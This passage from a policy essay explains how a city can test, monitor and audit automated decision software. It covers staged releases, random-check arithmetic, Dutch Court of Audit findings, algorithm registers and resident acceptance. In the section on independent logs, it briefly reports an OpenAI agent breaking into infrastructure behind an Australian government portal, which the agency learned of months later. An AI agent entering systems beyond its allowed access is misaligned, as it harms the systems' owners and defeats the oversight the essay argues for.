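The next step is to let the software decide some real cases. Choosing them by lottery is better than letting the department choose, because the department may pick the easy ones. Half of the eligible applications go to the software and half to officials, and the city compares errors, complaints and the time it takes to correct mistakes.

Before the release begins, the council should decide what would end it. Suppose it will tolerate errors in 1 percent of parking permits. Officials check each of the first 500 automated decisions, and the city stops the release if they find an eleventh error. If the true error rate is 1 percent, they should find about five errors and have only about a 1 percent chance of reaching eleven. If the true rate is 4 percent, they will almost certainly reach eleven. But at 2 percent, twice what the council tolerates, the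 release would continue more often than not. To catch a difference that small, the city would have to check more decisions or accept more false alarms.

For serious decisions, the release should be paused after one error rather than eleven. If a housing benefit is wrongly ended and the tenant can't pay her rent, that should be enough to pause the release until somebody has found the cause. The rule also needs a named person who has to apply it, because by the time an error appears the department may be counting on the savings, as happened with Robodebt.

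Coglianese and Lai recommend validating the system again soon after launch, before the agency loses staff whose skills it can't easily replace. They also recommend validating each later version. The city could replay the same 1,000 files whenever the supplier updates its model. It should add new files regularly and keep some secret from the supplier.

### Random checks that never stop

Once the software is running, officials can draw decisions at random and work out the right answers themselves. If a fault affects a share *f* of cases, the probability that it appears at least once in *n* random checks is:

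1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

A fault that affects 1 percent of cases has about a 95 percent chance of appearing in 300 checks (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it affects one case in 1,000, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the city would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent. The number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance is about three divided by the fraction of cases affected.

The formula assumes that the official recognises the fault when she sees it. If she recognises only 60 percent of the wrong decisions, the chance of catching the 1 percent fault in 300 checks drops to about 84 percent. If she finds no errors in 300 checks, the city can be fairly confident only that fewer than about 1 percent of decisions are wrong. With 50,000 decisions a year, that could still mean several hundred errors annually.

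More frequent checks also find faults sooner. On average, officials would need 100 checks to find a fault that affects 1 percent of cases. At 300 checks a year, that takes four months, by which time the software will have wronged about 167 people. At 1,200 checks a year, it would take one month, and the software would have wronged about 42. If each check takes two hours, 1,200 checks would require 2,400 hours a year, or the work of about one and a half officials.

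A sample drawn from all cases can easily miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose 500 of the city's yearly cases come from self-employed people, and a fault affects 5 percent of them, or 25 cases. That is one in 2,000 of all cases, so a sample of 300 would have only a 14 percent chance of including any of the 25. If officials instead drew 60 cases from the self-employed alone, the chance would be about 95 percent. The city should sample each small group separately, then weight the results by group size when it estimates the total across all cases.

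To do this, the city has to know who belongs to which group. It may not record disability or ethnic background, perhaps for good reasons. It could ask a sample of people to volunteer this information and keep their answers from the officials who decide cases. Some people would refuse, and those who distrust the city most might be the most likely to.

### What Dutch auditors found

The city's own checks depend on its employees. An outside auditor can ask questions they might avoid, such as whether the department tested the software at all. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines central government, developed a framework for auditing algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) because the government had no set of basic requirements for them. The framework covers governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics.

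*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied the framework to nine algorithms in use. Three met all the basic requirements: one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one that matches traffic fines to number plates, and one that checks benefit payments. The other six did not meet them all. The auditors chose the nine partly because they posed high risks or affected many people, so the failure rate may not be the same across all Dutch government algorithms.

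Some of the faults concerned the quality of decisions. The identity-data office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check a crime-prediction system for bias. Other faults concerned security. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The housing-benefit system failed on IT controls of this kind. This failure exposes tenants to risk but doesn't show that the system calculated their benefits wrongly.

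In May 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published an audit of a police system called iTrechter. Cameras read the number plates of passing cars, the system compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour, and officers decide whether to follow up a match. The court's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* tested 48 risks and concluded that the police controlled most of them well or partly. Profiles expire after a year at most, and officers and designers discuss them often.

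But the police did not record how many matches officers had followed up or how many of those had produced a result, so nobody could tell whether iTrechter worked better than officers' own judgment. The police had also skipped a legally required privacy assessment. In answers to parliament, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) added that about half of the profiles examined had no explicit justification for the personal data they used. The police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can happen when a profile describes behaviour that is also common in an innocent group.

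Thorough audits like this take time. The Netherlands Court of Audit examines three algorithms in its yearly audit, according to a letter from the Dutch interior ministry, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the court counted 433 AI systems that 70 government bodies were using or had used, so examining each one once at that rate would take about 144 years.

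A city may find it even harder to get an audit. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) notes that local and regional authorities use most of the public sector's AI systems, but that municipalities have limited oversight of them and only a few local audit bodies have examined them. The Dutch data-protection authority, AP, also observes that smaller public bodies more often fall behind in controlling AI because they lack staff. Cities that use the same permit software could share an auditor, who would also see whether a fault in one city occurred in the others.

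The auditor also needs records that the supplier does not control. McMullen writes in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that an OpenAI agent broke into infrastructure behind an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026, and that the agency learned of it from OpenAI in September. McMullen runs a company that sells security for AI agents, but the three-month delay is a good reason for a city to keep its own logs.

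### Registers with missing entries

A public register lists the algorithms a government uses and what each is for, so that journalists, auditors and residents know what to ask about. It is useful only if it is reasonably complete. In 2024, Dutch auditors found that only 5 percent of 433 government AI systems were in the national register.

In a second letter, in September 2025, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties reported that the register had grown to 1,000 algorithms, from 675 at the start of that year. Parliament was still worried about the pace, and ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The ministry saw no need yet for a legal duty to register, but asked the government's internal auditors to test the quality and completeness of the entries. The total doesn't show how complete the register is, because it includes simpler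 algorithms and those of local authorities, and nobody knows how many there should be.

In Britain, central departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. *The Silent Algorithm*, in HKS Student Policy Review, reports that the American federal inventory for 2025 lists more than 3,600 uses of AI at 57 agencies. The difference is probably due more to what each government counts than to how much AI it uses.

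Entries can also be misleading. The Dutch auditors found that government bodies had not weighed the risks of more than half of their AI systems and had an incentive to classify systems as low risk. Slides by van Noordt (2024), of the Court of Audit, quote one body that had labelled relatively simple AI as "minimal" risk and expected to reclassify some systems when it did the actual classification.

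To test its register, the example city could have an auditor draw 50 decision letters at random, trace each to the system that produced it and look for that system in the register. If one letter in ten came from an unregistered system, the auditor would almost certainly find at least one such letter. This test would miss software that never produces a letter, such as a program whose scores determine whom inspectors visit. To find such software, the auditor could go through the city's payments to software companies.

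### Whether the audits changed anything

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the state secretary for digitisation promised immediate action in response to the audit. But the auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because those responses seemed to conflict with her intentions.

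The auditors had recommended regular checks for bias. Four years later, they found that the police had no measures against indirect discrimination in iTrechter, a different system from the one they criticised in 2022. The police may have repaired the earlier system, but they had not applied the lesson to iTrechter. In its annual report for 2023, the data-protection authority said that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry into the childcare-benefits affair, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

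An audit of criminal records seems to have achieved more. Some Dutch criminal judgments carry the wrong person's name, so an innocent person may acquire a criminal record. The agency that keeps the records had been asking the justice ministry since 2012 how to deal with such cases. In their report on 2024, the auditors called the lack of rules a serious shortcoming, and within a year the ministry drew up a legal analysis and a procedure. The auditors then returned and made their finding less severe.

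The people affected have gained less so far. The agency knew of at least 867 judgments with a wrong name, and the authorities did not fully resolve any of these cases in 2025. Software still copies name changes from other government registers into the criminal-justice database before the agency checks them. By then, prosecutors and courts can already see a name that may be wrong. The auditors asked the ministry to revise this practice. The ministry decided to continue it for a limited time, with monitoring, rather than stop abruptly.

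The ministry left the question open for more than a decade, then acted within a year of the audit. It might have acted anyway, but the timing suggests that a public verdict and a return visit can speed up a response. The city's auditor should publish a date for rechecking each recommendation, and the council should ask the responsible manager to attend.

Switching off a faulty system is not always an improvement. The Dutch auditors noted that when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor who recommends a shutdown should compare the officials' expected errors with the software's, as the council should have done before the launch.

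### Acceptance and legitimacy

A council will also want to know whether residents accept the software. Coglianese and Lai mention that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who have had a dispute are more likely to return than those who never had one. For a council, return rates would be poor evidence of acceptance, because a tenant, unlike an eBay customer, cannot go elsewhere for her housing benefit.

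Researchers often study acceptance by asking people to judge invented decisions whose details vary at random. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and found that explaining the decision did more for people's trust than opening the algorithm to inspection, although the effects differed between the two situations. Martin and Waldman (2023), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, studied decisions by companies and found that notices and impact assessments did not generally make a decision seem more legitimate. The chance to appeal helped when the outcome was bad, but most of that benefit disappeared if the decision relied on arbitrary or morally dubious factors. These results are only a rough guide for a city, because people who imagine losing a benefit may react differently from people who have lost one.

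During the limited release, the city could test its letter by randomly sending each person one of two versions. Suppose 60 percent of 400 people find the decision fair after the plain version, and 70 percent of another 400 do after a warmer one. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But if random checks then showed that people with wrong decisions appealed less often after the warmer letter, that letter would have made the city's errors more acceptable and harder to correct. The city should choose the letter that helps people recognise a mistake.

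The legitimacy of a city's authority depends on whether the city has a lawful power to decide, uses a fair procedure and answers for the result. Acceptance is a separate matter of people's attitudes or behaviour. Many Australians paid their Robodebt demands without challenging them, even though the demands were unlawful, and a driver may resent a parking fine that the city imposed properly. A survey can warn the council that people find a letter confusing or distrust a system, but even 90 percent approval would not justify an unlawful decision about the other 10 percent.

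### Measures for the example city

The council needs a short list of figures that it can compare from year to year. Before it sees the results, it should set the level of each figure at which it will act. It shouldn't combine the figures into one score, because a good result for correction speed could then hide a high error rate in one group.

Small samples also limit what the figures can show. If officials find six errors in 300 checks, their best estimate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent. A rise to nine errors the next year might be chance. And some measures can discourage honesty. A department that finds a three-year-old fault will report a long time to discovery, and if the council punishes it for that, other departments will have a reason not to look for old faults.

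The levels in the table are examples. A council might choose stricter ones for housing benefits than for parking permits.

| Measure | How the city obtains it | When the council should act |
|---|---|---|
| Error by group | Separate random samples for each group, compared with officials' past errors | A group's error rate is twice the average, or higher than it was under officials |
| Severe errors | A person investigates every ended housing benefit | One tenant wrongly loses the money for her rent |
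| Time to discovery | Logs show the first wrong decision, and staff record when somebody recognised the fault | More than 30 days |
| Share of errors corrected | Corrected errors divided by the total that random checks suggest | Less than half |
| Reviewers' detection of planted errors | Invented files with known answers | Reviewers miss more than one in five |
| Successful citizen objections | A count of changes that objections stopped, with a survey of whether voters had heard of the changes | No successful objections, and few voters had heard of the changes |
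| Time to manual operation | Practice shutdowns | Officials need more than two working days to start deciding urgent claims |
| A named answerable person for each decision type | The auditor asks each person to explain a recent decision and show how to stop the software | A name is missing, or the person cannot do both |
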